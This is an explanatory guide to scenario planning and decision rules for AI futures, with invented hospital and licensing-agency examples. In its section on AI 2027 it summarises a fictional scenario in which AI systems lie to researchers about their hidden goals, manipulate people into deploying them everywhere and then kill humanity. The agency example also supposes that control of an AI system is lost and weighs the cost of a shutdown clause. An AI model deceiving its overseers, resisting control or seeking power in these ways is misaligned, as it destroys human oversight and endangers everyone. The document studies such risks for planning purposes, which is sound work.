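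It dropped job losses and rapid uptake of AI, among other factors, because it treated them as consequences of things like capability and competition. The British team treats both as uncertainties. This is a substantial disagreement about how the world works. Planners don't need to vary uptake separately if it simply follows from capability and a few other conditions, but they do if, for example, hospitals can refuse good technology for years.

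The Centre then checked pairs and triplets of statements, and it published its reasons for several exclusions. These show how much judgement can go into a "consistency" check:

- It excluded an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as urgent enough. But governments can race towards something that nobody has yet achieved, as the United States did when it set out to build an atomic bomb.
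- It excluded powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policy.
- It excluded unsolved AI alignment, the problem of making AI share its developer's goals, in futures without automated research, because alignment would matter less there.
- It excluded a developer with a clear lead of at least a year alongside a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. An American front-runner would indeed contradict a narrow American lead. But the Centre defines that lead as less than a year, and a Chinese front-runner would satisfy this definition if we read it literally. The rule therefore also removes a future in which China is a year ahead.

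Only the last of these resembles a logical contradiction, and only when the front-runner is American. The four rules together would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre reduced these to about ten by grouping similar futures and asking whether changing one factor would alter the implications for policy. Most of the final reduction therefore depended on what the team thought was relevant. Because the rules are published, outsiders can at least find and dispute such choices, which they can seldom do with a two-by-two grid.

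After feedback from 20 experts, the Centre arrived at five main scenarios. In Plateau, progress stalls, and either a quiet "bright winter" or a wave of cyberattacks follows. In Big AI, a few large companies lead steady progress. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident in the late 2020s slows development and leads either to licensed development under tight control or to an unstable pause. Arms Race ends in war over Taiwan or a long standoff, and Takeoff leads to superintelligence. The Centre chose not to assign likelihoods to the scenarios.

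This set covers international conflict and treaties more than the British set does, and jobs less. Its scenarios also proceed year by year, so readers can see when two futures that start alike begin to differ.

### Cross-impact balances

Two outcomes can be compatible even when one makes the other very unlikely. Planners who want a stricter test can use cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001. They estimate how strongly each outcome promotes or inhibits every outcome of the other uncertainties. A combination passes only if each of its outcomes gets at least as much net support from the others as any alternative would.

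The following table illustrates this with the hospital's three uncertainties. A positive number means an influence towards "yes", and a negative number means an influence towards "no". The figures are invented, and a real study would score each outcome separately.

| If this is true | Push on agents' ability | Push on permission in law | Push on other hospitals working without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
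| Agents can handle every referral | – | +2 | +1 |
| Agents cannot | – | −2 | −3 |
| Law lets agents act without staff | +1 | – | +1 |
| Law does not | −1 | – | −3 |
| Most other hospitals work without staff | 0 | +1 | – |
| Most other hospitals keep staff | 0 | −1 | – |

One possible future combines capable agents, a permissive law and hospitals that keep their staff. The permissive law adds +1 to the agents' ability, which is consistent with capable agents. The law receives +2 from capable agents and −1 from the hospitals' staff, who would lobby for their jobs, and the total of +1 is consistent with a permissive law. But the hospitals receive +1 from the agents' ability and +1 from the law, which should move them to a service without staff, so the combination fails.

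Of the five combinations that survived the pairwise check, only two pass this test: the one where all three answers are yes and the one where all three are no. The slow-adoption future fails, but it would pass if planners decided that ability and permission alone would not persuade hospitals to remove their staff. They would then replace the two +1 scores in the last column with zeros, which would bring the total for the other hospitals to zero and tie the two outcomes. A one-point change to each of two scores therefore determines whether the board hears about this future.

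For larger problems, software does the arithmetic. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, argues that intuition cannot deal with so many connections. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and about half of these influences matter in typical studies. Psychological research suggests that people can reliably handle at most seven, or perhaps nine, interacting elements. In the book's teaching example, the test reduces 486 possible combinations for an imaginary country to ten. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a much larger model, with ten global systems that each have three to five possible states.

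Software can check every combination, but its results depend on the quality of the scores. Weimer-Jehle acknowledges that the method studies people's mental models of reality rather than reality itself. It also favours internally consistent futures, so it may reject a transition period in which the law or institutions have not yet adapted to technology. Many of the AI developments that planners need to know about may happen in such a period.

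A formal test can also reveal futures that people overlooked. Schweizer and Kriegler, whose work appears among Weimer-Jehle's case studies, applied cross-impact balances to the emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel published in 2000. They found that the main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set contained too few futures with very carbon-intensive development, even though such futures were internally consistent.

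### How many to keep

Most users want three to six scenarios, according to Weimer-Jehle. The British team kept five, and Hobbs and colleagues kept four, with eight variants for readers who need more detail. If there are only two scenarios, people may see them as a good future and a bad one, and if there are three, they may treat the middle one as a forecast. Few people will remember which is which in a set of ten.

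The better guide is whether a scenario would change the decision. Five combinations passed the hospital's pairwise check. In two of them, the law requires staff, so the board must pay for staff whether or not the agents need help. The board could merge these two when deciding the budget. It should keep them separate if it is negotiating an option to expand the agents' role later, because if the law changed, that option would be valuable only with capable agents.

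Planners often let experts make the final choice, which can eliminate the futures most worth considering. People find a future plausible partly because it is familiar, and a vote gives little weight to a minority with a good argument. If ten experts each vote for five of 13 combinations, and only three of them understand why hospitals might resist capable AI agents, the slow-adoption future gets three votes and probably loses.

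The British team reduced this danger by asking its experts to vote for diverse and informative scenarios instead of likely ones. But it had already removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent, so the experts could not choose those. Experts can also widen a set when planners ask them what is missing. The Centre for Future Generations had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after reviewers suggested that countries might settle into a long rivalry, it included both endings.

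Planners can keep surprising futures under consideration by removing only outright contradictions at the consistency stage and recording every other objection as a doubt. They can then reserve one place in the set for a combination that most of the group finds unlikely but at least one member can explain. Shell's planners gave such a place to their "three-miracles" scenario. A computer search for conditions in which a particular plan fails can also find candidate scenarios that nobody would have voted for.

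## Writing each scenario step by step

The hospital group now has several sets of outcomes that could occur together. In one, AI agents can handle every referral and the law lets them work alone, yet most hospitals keep their staff. To become a scenario, this set needs an explanation of why hospitals would go on paying people for work that machines could do.

Planners supply the explanation by writing a story. Van der Heijden observes that a story packs a complicated set of events into a form people can grasp and remember. Writing one also exposes gaps. For example, if two groups are heading for a conflict that never happens, the writer has to explain how they avoided it.

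Some writers compose each scenario freely, as a novelist might. In a guided narrative, the writer instead answers a fixed sequence of questions. "Guided narrative" is not a settled term in scenario planning, and the sequence below combines steps from several published methods.

1. Starting state: what is true now, and what do people take for granted?
2. First change: what happens to upset one of those assumptions?
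3. Gains and losses: who is better off, and who is worse off?
4. Responses: what does each of them do about it?
5. Consequences: what do those responses cause when they meet?
6. End state: what is the world like at the chosen date or milestone?
7. Consistency check: does any part contradict another, and does everyone have a reason to act as they do?

### Working through the questions

People often don't notice what they take for granted. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues start with an organisation's unspoken picture of the future, which they call its "ghost scenario". At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions the business relied on. The management team then chose three or four to challenge.

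Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, used cards to find its first changes. One card might read "AI creates highly skilled jobs", and its partner "AI displaces workers on a large scale". Groups of staff and outsiders used these cards to map a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a particular outcome by 2040. Unum's strategy ran only to 2030, but the extra ten years encouraged people to consider a wider range of futures.

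Asking who gains, who loses and how they respond ensures that people, as well as technology, shape events in the story. Lindgren and Bandhold (2003), in *Scenario Planning*, recommend "drama thinking", which treats the future as a play that the characters shape by reacting to one another. The Government Office for Science suggests acting this out in groups. Each group plays one interested party, judges the scenario from that party's point of view and decides how to respond. This works best when people play someone unlike themselves, so a civil servant might play a company. A long scenario may need several rounds, because each set of consequences creates new winners and losers.

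If planners have already chosen a combination of outcomes, the writer knows the ending and has to find a path to it, which makes it tempting to contrive events. A writer who can reach the ending only through a string of coincidences should tell the planners, because the combination may be less plausible than it looked in the table.

Here is the hospital's slow-adoption future, written in this way:

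- Starting state (early 2027): AI agents draft replies to referrals, and hospital clerks approve each one.
- First change (2028): A new agent handles every referral in a long trial without a serious error, and the law lets it work alone.
- Gains and losses: Suppliers can sell more, and hospitals can save on salaries. Clerks may lose their jobs, and insurers may have to pay for mistakes that nobody noticed.
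- Responses: Suppliers cut prices. The clerks' union threatens to strike. Insurers double the premium for any hospital that removes its clerks.
- Consequences (2029–2031): The higher premium cancels out the savings, so most hospitals keep their clerks and the union drops its threat. The clerks start approving replies without reading them.
- End state (December 2032): Most hospitals pay for both agents and clerks, but the clerks could no longer run the service alone.
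- Consistency check: The union has a reason to back down. But why does no insurer offer a lower premium?

The story shows that a hospital may keep its clerks and still lose their skills, which the table of combinations did not show. The story leaves out whether this hospital signs its contract, because the board will later test that decision against it.

The scenario fails the check because by 2032 insurers would have about four years of results from the new agents, and one insurer could win customers by charging less. The writer could keep the ending by adding a cause for premiums to stay high, such as a huge court award in 2030 that frightens every insurer, but the ending would then depend on one more event. Or the writer could let premiums fall and the clerks lose their jobs, in which case the story belongs to a different combination.

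A language model can do some of the drafting. Unum and Fazer gave their workshop results to one, and Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time to produce the narratives and videos by 40% at Unum and 50% at Fazer. Fazer also asked the model why each future might be implausible, then had outside experts review the descriptions.

### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without starting from an ending. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an end. They then discarded the story and started again, repeating the process many times until they had a version they found plausible.

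Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the same method in 2021 for a shorter story, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, and used it as the basis for 2023. He worked this way because writers usually arrange events to reach an ending they already have in mind, while real events run from past to future. He found the work humbling. Some developments seemed implausible to him even as he wrote them, but he could think of nothing more plausible.

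*AI 2027* drew on more material: extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (in which people play out a crisis in the roles of those involved), and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team first finished an ending in which the leading AI company races ahead, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

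The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 it and its rivals sell AI agents that are useful but unreliable. In 2026 China, short of computing power, gathers its new chips in one enormous data centre. In 2027 OpenBrain automates coding and then most of its research, and progress speeds up sharply. China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's newer systems develop goals of their own, and researchers catch one lying about work that could expose those goals. The news leaks, and OpenBrain must decide whether to slow down with China only months behind.

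In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI uses the rivalry with China to persuade people to deploy it everywhere, including in the armed forces. Once it has enough robots that it no longer needs people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a less capable model, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can monitor. It eventually creates a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee mostly uses its power well, though nothing in the story forces it to.

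Both endings share all events up to the decision, including the rapid progress of 2027, so they contrast two responses to fast progress and can't help anyone prepare for slow progress. Other writers have changed the premises instead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals begin three to nine months behind, but *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) gives the company two competitors only one month behind going into 2027.

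The team's modal (single most likely) year for AGI was 2027, and their medians were somewhat later, but the title led many readers to think that they expected AGI in 2027. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%, and there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

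In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", roughly meaning that four-fifths of the futures they considered would be slower.

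### Why detail convinces people

Every detail in a story is another chance for it to be wrong. The chance that A and B both happen is never greater than the chance that A happens. This is called the conjunction rule, and people often break it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second description fits her better, and 85% of the students chose it. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable than the first.

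The mistake was less common among students trained in statistics, but many still made it. When students rated the likelihood of each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% of undergraduates rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller, as did 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

The same error affects predictions. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Students likewise gave an average of 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North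 America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so no contrast with another version could have led them to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Planners can use this by asking in how many of 100 possible futures an event occurs.

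The forecasters' answers were inconsistent, but the experiment cannot show which group was further from the truth. The invasion may have made the suspension seem too likely, or it may have reminded people of a cause that the other group had overlooked, in which case the other group's estimate was too low. Planners write scenarios partly to find overlooked causes. When they find one, they should raise their estimate for the outcome in general, not only for the scenario that includes that cause.

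If a story has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%. A reader who found every step believable could easily believe the whole story, even though it would probably be wrong.

One explanation, from Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), is that people judge how likely something is by imagining how it could happen. The more easily they can imagine a path to it, the more likely it seems. In one example, two travellers reach the airport 30 minutes late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both had expected to miss their flights, but 96% of students thought the second man would be more upset, because it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than 30.

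Kahneman and Tversky suggested that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. This would explain why people don't multiply the probabilities of the links. They also expected the heuristic to favour stories in which dramatic events cause the turning points, and to make people underestimate gradual change. They presented these ideas as informal observations and hypotheses, not results. If they are right, a story about AI escaping its developer will seem too likely compared with one in which thousands of organisations each delay using AI for their own small reasons.

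### When an improbable story is useful

Planners reply that a story meant for testing a plan need not be probable. A fire drill may assume that smoke has filled the east staircase at ten o'clock on a Tuesday. Nobody expects that exact fire, but the drill can still reveal that the west door is locked. The hospital's story about insurers will almost certainly not happen as written either, but it can prompt the board to ask how clerks would keep their skills if agents did most of the work, a question that matters in many other futures.

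Even in van der Heijden's wind tunnel, the test conditions have to be plausible and practical to plan for. Few organisations would plan for a worldwide nuclear war, even though it is possible. Tversky and Kahneman agree with the planners that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against relying on scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

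Defenders also point out that each step in a good story helps to cause the next, so the steps are not independent. Suppose automated AI research and the theft of a leading model each have a 50% chance of happening. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. But if automated research makes models so valuable that the chance of theft rises to 80%, the chance of both is 40%.

This defence has limits. Both events together are still less likely than either alone. It also depends on what the 90% in the earlier calculation means. If each step has a 90% chance on its own, strong links between the steps could raise the chance of the whole story from 35% to as much as 90%. But a reader usually judges how likely each step is given everything that has happened so far. If each of those estimates is 90%, they already account for the links, and the chance of all ten steps is still 35%.

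However, a story's ending can be likely even when the whole story is unlikely. If thirty different stories all lead to superintelligence by 2030, only one of them can come true, and each has a 1% chance, then superintelligence by 2030 has a 30% chance. In the case of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's systems could become dangerous even if China never stole a model. The scenario's many details are therefore a good reason to doubt the exact story, but a much weaker reason to doubt its main warning.

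The reply that a story is only a test fails when people use the story as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy, so they cannot use that reply to answer doubts about probability. They argue instead that concrete predictions force writers to notice questions they would otherwise miss, and let everyone see later who was right. Kokotajlo also argued in 2021 that critics should compare such a story with equally detailed ones written at the same time. That is a fair way to judge the writer's skill, but the best of many improbable stories may still be improbable, and a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety also needs to know how likely the main events are.

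The reply also fails when planners must trade one danger against another. The hospital can add a clause to its contract at little cost, even if the story behind it is unlikely. But if it can afford either to keep fifty clerks or to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks, it has to judge which danger is greater, and it can't learn that from two well-written stories.

Readers may take a scenario as a forecast even when planners intend it only as a test. In one prompt, Fazer asked a language model to make a description of the future "more captivating", and Unum turned its scenarios into three-minute videos. Both helped managers engage with the work, but a vivid scenario may seem more likely than a dull one for no good reason. Planners can reduce this risk by cutting any detail that would not affect the decision and giving their least dramatic scenario as much care as the most dramatic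 one.

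## Testing candidate plans against every scenario

Once planners have a finished set of scenarios, they can use windtunnelling, which means testing each candidate plan against every scenario to see where it works and where it fails.

The term comes from aircraft design. Engineers cannot predict from equations alone how an aircraft will behave, so they build a model, test it in a wind tunnel under conditions like those of take-off, cruising and crosswinds, change the design and test it again. For van der Heijden, the plan is the model and the scenarios are the test conditions. The results matter mainly because they show how to improve the plan. He would stay ready to test the plan again even after the organisation adopts it, because the world may not develop as anyone expected.

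Planners should finalize their scenarios before anyone scores a plan, and if a plan fails in one of them, they should revise the plan. Otherwise, a manager who likes a plan can soften the scenario in which it fails, perhaps without noticing. If the test reveals a danger that the scenarios left out, planners can add a scenario, but they must then score every plan again.

The scenarios still have to suit the organisation. Van der Heijden wants managers to spell out what makes their organisation succeed before writing any scenarios, and he thinks other people's scenarios will fit only by coincidence. The Government Office for Science instead publishes one set for all departments and asks each to work out what the scenarios would mean for its own area. A department can use these shared scenarios safely as long as it adds its own details before scoring its plans.

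Planners record the results in a table with a row for each plan and a column for each scenario. Van der Heijden describes a multinational company under heavy pressure to leave South Africa in the early 1990s. It could withdraw, carry on as it was, make only short-term investments or invest for the long term. The table set these choices against four scenarios: the old government hangs on, a weak government presides over a long transition, a popular government spends more than the country can afford, or conditions slowly improve for everyone. Each row shows how much a plan depends on which scenario occurs. Van der Heijden warns against marking one column as the most likely, because that removes the uncertainty before anyone has made the decision.

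### Three plans for one agency

In this invented example, a British government agency that processes licence applications is choosing between three plans for AI agents:

- Plan A: agents from a single supplier handle every application by themselves.
- Plan B: the agency introduces agents from two suppliers in stages, and an official approves each decision.
- Plan C: the agency runs a small pilot in one office.

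The agency's analysts use the five UK scenarios to estimate the net benefit of each plan up to the end of 2030, compared with the cost of running the service as it is now. All figures are in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full rollout | −20 | −60 | 100 | 80 | −150 |
| B: staged rollout | 15 | 20 | 70 | 65 | −40 |
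| C: small pilot | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −10 |

Plan A does very well when the agents are capable and mostly follow instructions. In Slow Burn, they make too many mistakes to justify their cost, and in Open Frontier, criminals flood them with forged applications. In Take-Off, the agency loses control of its only system and has no staff left to do the work.

The agency can first discard a plan if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-universal agreement among researchers on this step. It rules out no plans here, because A is best in two scenarios, B in two and C in one. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining plans, only reasonable ways.

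The agency's choice depends on the rule it uses to compare the plans. If it compares their best results (100 for A, 70 for B and 10 for C), it chooses A. If it compares their worst results (−150 for A, −40 for B and −10 for C), it chooses C. If it compares their average results, with the five scenarios weighted equally (−10 for A, 26 for B and 3 for C), it chooses B.

The remaining rule uses regret, the gap between a plan's result in a scenario and the best result any candidate plan achieves there. In Augmented Growth the best result is A's 100, so B's regret is 30 and C's is 90. In Take-Off the best result is C's −10, so A's regret is 140 and B's is 30.

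| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 90 |

The agency then picks B, the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Whatever happens, it will be at most £30m worse off than if it had chosen the best of the three plans for that future.

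### What each rule assumes

An agency that compares plans only by their best results acts as if the future will suit whichever plan it chooses. It would still choose A if the loss in Take-Off were £5 billion. Van der Heijden, following the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars, would consider such a gamble only if the organisation could survive the worst case.

An agency that looks only at worst results acts as if the worst is certain to happen. It would give up £60m in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy to avoid losing an extra £30m in Take-Off. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of how economists handle uncertainty about climate change, describes this rule as often too conservative. The rule makes more sense when the worst case is death or bankruptcy, which no gain elsewhere can make up for. Its result also depends heavily on which scenarios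 are in the set. Without Take-Off, the worst results would be −60 for A, 15 for B and 5 for C, and the cautious choice would be B. This is a good reason to settle the set before anyone knows the scores.

The regret rule treats a missed gain as equal to a loss of the same size. Plan B has a regret of 30 in both Augmented Growth and Take-Off. In Augmented Growth the agency gains £70m when it could have gained £100m, and in Take-Off it loses £40m when it could have lost £10m. A minister who has to explain the result to Parliament may care far more about the loss.

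Giving the five scenarios equal weight is an implicit judgement about how likely each pace of AI progress is. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and accelerates in one, so equal weights imply a 40% chance that it slows, a 40% chance that it continues and a 20% chance that it accelerates. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its work, so it did not intend the number of scenarios of each kind to represent them. Adding a second scenario about accelerating progress would have raised the weight on acceleration from a fifth to a third, even though acceleration would have been no more likely.

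Different weights can lead to a different choice. If the agency gives a third of the weight to each speed of progress, B's average falls from 26 to 15, but B still comes first. With 45% on Augmented Growth, 45% on Transformation Economy and 10% on Take-Off, A comes first, averaging 66 to B's 57 or so. An agency that uses an average should therefore state its weights and defend them, which may be hard. In a discussion of missing survey data, Dominitz and Manski warn that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing the probabilities they start from.

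Planners can use probabilities for the things they know well and another rule for the rest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of a model that links the climate and the economy. It averages over uncertain numbers within each version. Experts disagree about how likely each version is to be right, so it then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. The agency could use past records to estimate how many staff will resign each year, without putting a probability on Take-Off.

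### Adding a shutdown clause

The wind tunnel is mainly for improving plans, and the agency would miss that if it stopped after applying a rule. Plan B makes money in four scenarios but loses £40m in the fifth, so the obvious next step is to find out why it loses money there and change the plan.

Suppose the loss comes mostly from the weeks needed to remove the agents from the service. The agency adds a clause to both contracts that lets it switch the agents off within a day, and it keeps enough trained staff to take over. This costs £5m in each of the first four scenarios and reduces the overall loss in Take-Off by £25m. The results for the new plan, B with shutdown, are 10, 15, 65, 60 and −15.

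The worst result improves from −40 to −15, and the equally weighted average rises slightly, from 26 to 27. The clause also cuts the regret in Take-Off from 30 to 5, but its cost raises the regret in Augmented Growth, and therefore the maximum regret, from 30 to 35. An agency that strictly followed the regret rule would reject the clause, even though it costs £5m and avoids a £25m loss in Take-Off.

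On average, the clause pays for itself if the chance of Take-Off is more than one in six (about 17%), because a one-in-six chance of saving £25m balances a five-in-six chance of wasting £5m. The board therefore only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, and it may buy the clause at a lower chance if it especially wants to avoid a large loss.

An official now points out that nobody has considered buying ordinary software without any AI. If this plan, D, breaks even in every scenario, the best result in Take-Off becomes 0 instead of C's −10, which raises the regret of every other plan there by 10.

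| Plan | Worst result | Maximum regret before D | Maximum regret after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −150 | 140 | 150 |
| B | −40 | 30 | 40 |
| B with shutdown | −15 | 35 | 35 |
| C | −10 | 90 | 90 |
| D: no AI | 0 | – | 100 |

B with shutdown now has a lower maximum regret than B, which reverses their order even though neither plan has changed and D itself ranks fourth out of five. Many decision theorists count this as a serious fault in the regret rule, because an option that nobody wants should not affect the choice between two others. It also lets people manipulate the result. For example, a supplier could suggest an extra option just to make a rival's plan look worse. Defenders of the rule can reply that the agency learned from considering D that it could have avoided the whole loss in Take-Off.

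One way to reduce the problem is to compare every option within a range. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines how an AI developer should divide its computing power among research, safety work and customers. It tests fixed shares, in steps of half a percentage point, under 13 sets of assumptions about how well safety research works. It measures regret in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe instead of pounds. The steps are so small that adding another fixed share would hardly change the ranking. But the comparison leaves out other kinds of plan, such as increasing the safety share as AI becomes more capable, and including one of these could change the ranking.

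The agency could also set a limit on the loss it can accept. If the limit is £20m, then C, D and B with shutdown are acceptable in all five scenarios, while A and the original B are not. B with shutdown does better than C and D in the first four scenarios and loses at most £15m more than they do in Take-Off. It is therefore robust, meaning that it does acceptably well in all or most scenarios, although it isn't the best plan in any. The limit is a judgement, and at £10m only C and D would pass.

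No rule can protect the agency from a future that is missing from the table. If both suppliers went bankrupt in 2028, for example, the agency could not tell from these scores what would happen to the service.

### Starting from the plan's failures

Five scenarios can test only five combinations of conditions, and a plan may fail under a combination nobody thought to write about. Robust decision making, developed mainly at RAND, uses computers to test far more combinations. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the method's purpose as making better decisions instead of better predictions.

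Participants first agree on their goals, the plans they could adopt, the uncertainties, and a model that connects all three. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and run it again. People who disagree about which futures are likely can still take part, because they only have to agree on which ones are worth testing. They may find that the same plan works in most of them.

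The search for what the failures have in common is called scenario discovery. Robert Lempert and Benjamin Bryant, who both worked on the 2013 summary, helped to develop it. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) explains that the method defines a scenario as a set of future conditions in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Analysts therefore start with the plan and derive the scenarios from its failures, whereas ordinary scenario planners write the scenarios before testing the plan. Analysts can still prevent people from adjusting the test to suit a plan by settling the model, the range of each uncertainty and the definition of failure before the first run.

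The agency could do this with plan B. Suppose its analysts simulate 1,000 futures, varying the suppliers' prices, the agents' error rates, the number of forged applications and the length of any breakdown. They count a future as a failure if the plan loses money, and B fails in 200 of them. (These figures are invented too.)

A common search method starts with all 1,000 futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one uncertainty, each time removing the slice that most raises the failure rate among the remaining futures. After many cuts, it might leave 150 futures in which both suppliers rent the same underlying AI model and that model is unavailable for more than ten days. Plan B fails in 135 of these (90%), which is about two-thirds of its 200 failures. The analysts could keep cutting until every remaining future was a failure, but those futures would then include fewer of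 the 200.

The agency had chosen two suppliers so that one could take over from the other, but the search shows that this may not work if both depend on the same model. None of the five UK scenarios covers this case, and workshop participants might never have thought of it. The agency can now require the suppliers to use different models, then run the test again.

As with equal weighting, the share of failures is a probability only if the mix of futures matches their real chances, so plan B's 200 failures don't mean it has a 20% chance of failing. If the analysts had included more futures with long breakdowns, the number would have been higher. The search also can't find a danger that the model leaves out, such as a strike, no matter how many runs the analysts do.

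Sytsma (2025) applied robust decision making to AI policy in *Managing AI's Economic Future*. Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures and scored them by growth, inequality, regret and how often they met a goal. The model separates automation that replaces people from automation that improves work machines already do. All the best packages strongly encouraged the second kind, whatever the policy objective, and Sytsma suggests combining this with moderate limits on the first. A government would find this hard to put into practice because, as Sytsma acknowledges, researchers still need better ways to tell the two kinds apart in real companies. All the runs used one model of the economy, so they show that the advice holds up when the model's numbers change, but they don't test whether it would hold up in a model with a different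 structure.

### Thousands of futures for the Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states applied this method on a much larger scale to the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Their study, published in 2012, combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures running to 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

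In the scenario discovery analysis, the existing way of managing the river was likely to fail in the lower part of the basin when both the river's long-term average flow fell below about 18.5 cubic kilometres (15 million acre-feet) a year and its average flow during an eight-year drought fell below about 16. Such conditions appear in the historical record, so the system could fail even if the future climate were no worse than the past.

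The team then tested four collections of measures. In futures with a declining water supply, the two collections that best protected the lake cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. One that gave more weight to the environment protected the lake less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. The simulated managers added the next measure on the list only when reservoir levels or the river's recent flow fell too low. Even so, they spent too much in the wettest futures and too little in the driest, and in many futures none of the collections was enough.

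RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists saving water in cities and on farms, and removing salt from groundwater, among the measures that consistently improved the river system across scenarios. Others, such as desalinating seawater, could help in futures that called for more investment. The states could therefore begin with the first group without agreeing on how dry the future would be.

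### What to do now and what to prepare

The agency can divide its own measures in a similar way. Wulf and colleagues recommend a core strategy plus several options, each drawn from a different scenario. The core should consist mainly of robust moves, which are worth making in all or nearly all scenarios. For the agency, these might include keeping a record of every decision an agent makes and storing its data in a form that any supplier can use. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) compare possible US tax and spending policies under several scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, and they consider policies that work across scenarios especially valuable.

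A hedge costs money in most scenarios but limits the damage in a few. The shutdown clause, for example, wastes £5m in four scenarios and saves £25m in the fifth. Calling a hedge robust because it makes the whole plan safer can hide its cost. The agency can justify good records without considering the odds, but to justify a hedge it has to compare the cost with the size and likelihood of the loss.

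An option to expand later lets an organisation start small without losing the chance to grow. Suppose the agency can pay £2m for the right to extend plan C's pilot to the whole service at today's prices. It would use this right in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it might earn £48m and £43m after the fee, instead of £10m and £5m. In the other three scenarios it would lose the £2m. C's equally weighted average would rise from 3 to 17, and its maximum regret would fall from 90 to 52. Plan C would still be worse than plan B on both measures, because the agency loses money while it waits. The option is also worthless if the agency recognises too late which future it is in. Van der Heijden therefore advises anyone who keeps options open to know in advance how they would change the plan in each scenario, to watch for signs of which one is arriving and to be able to act quickly.

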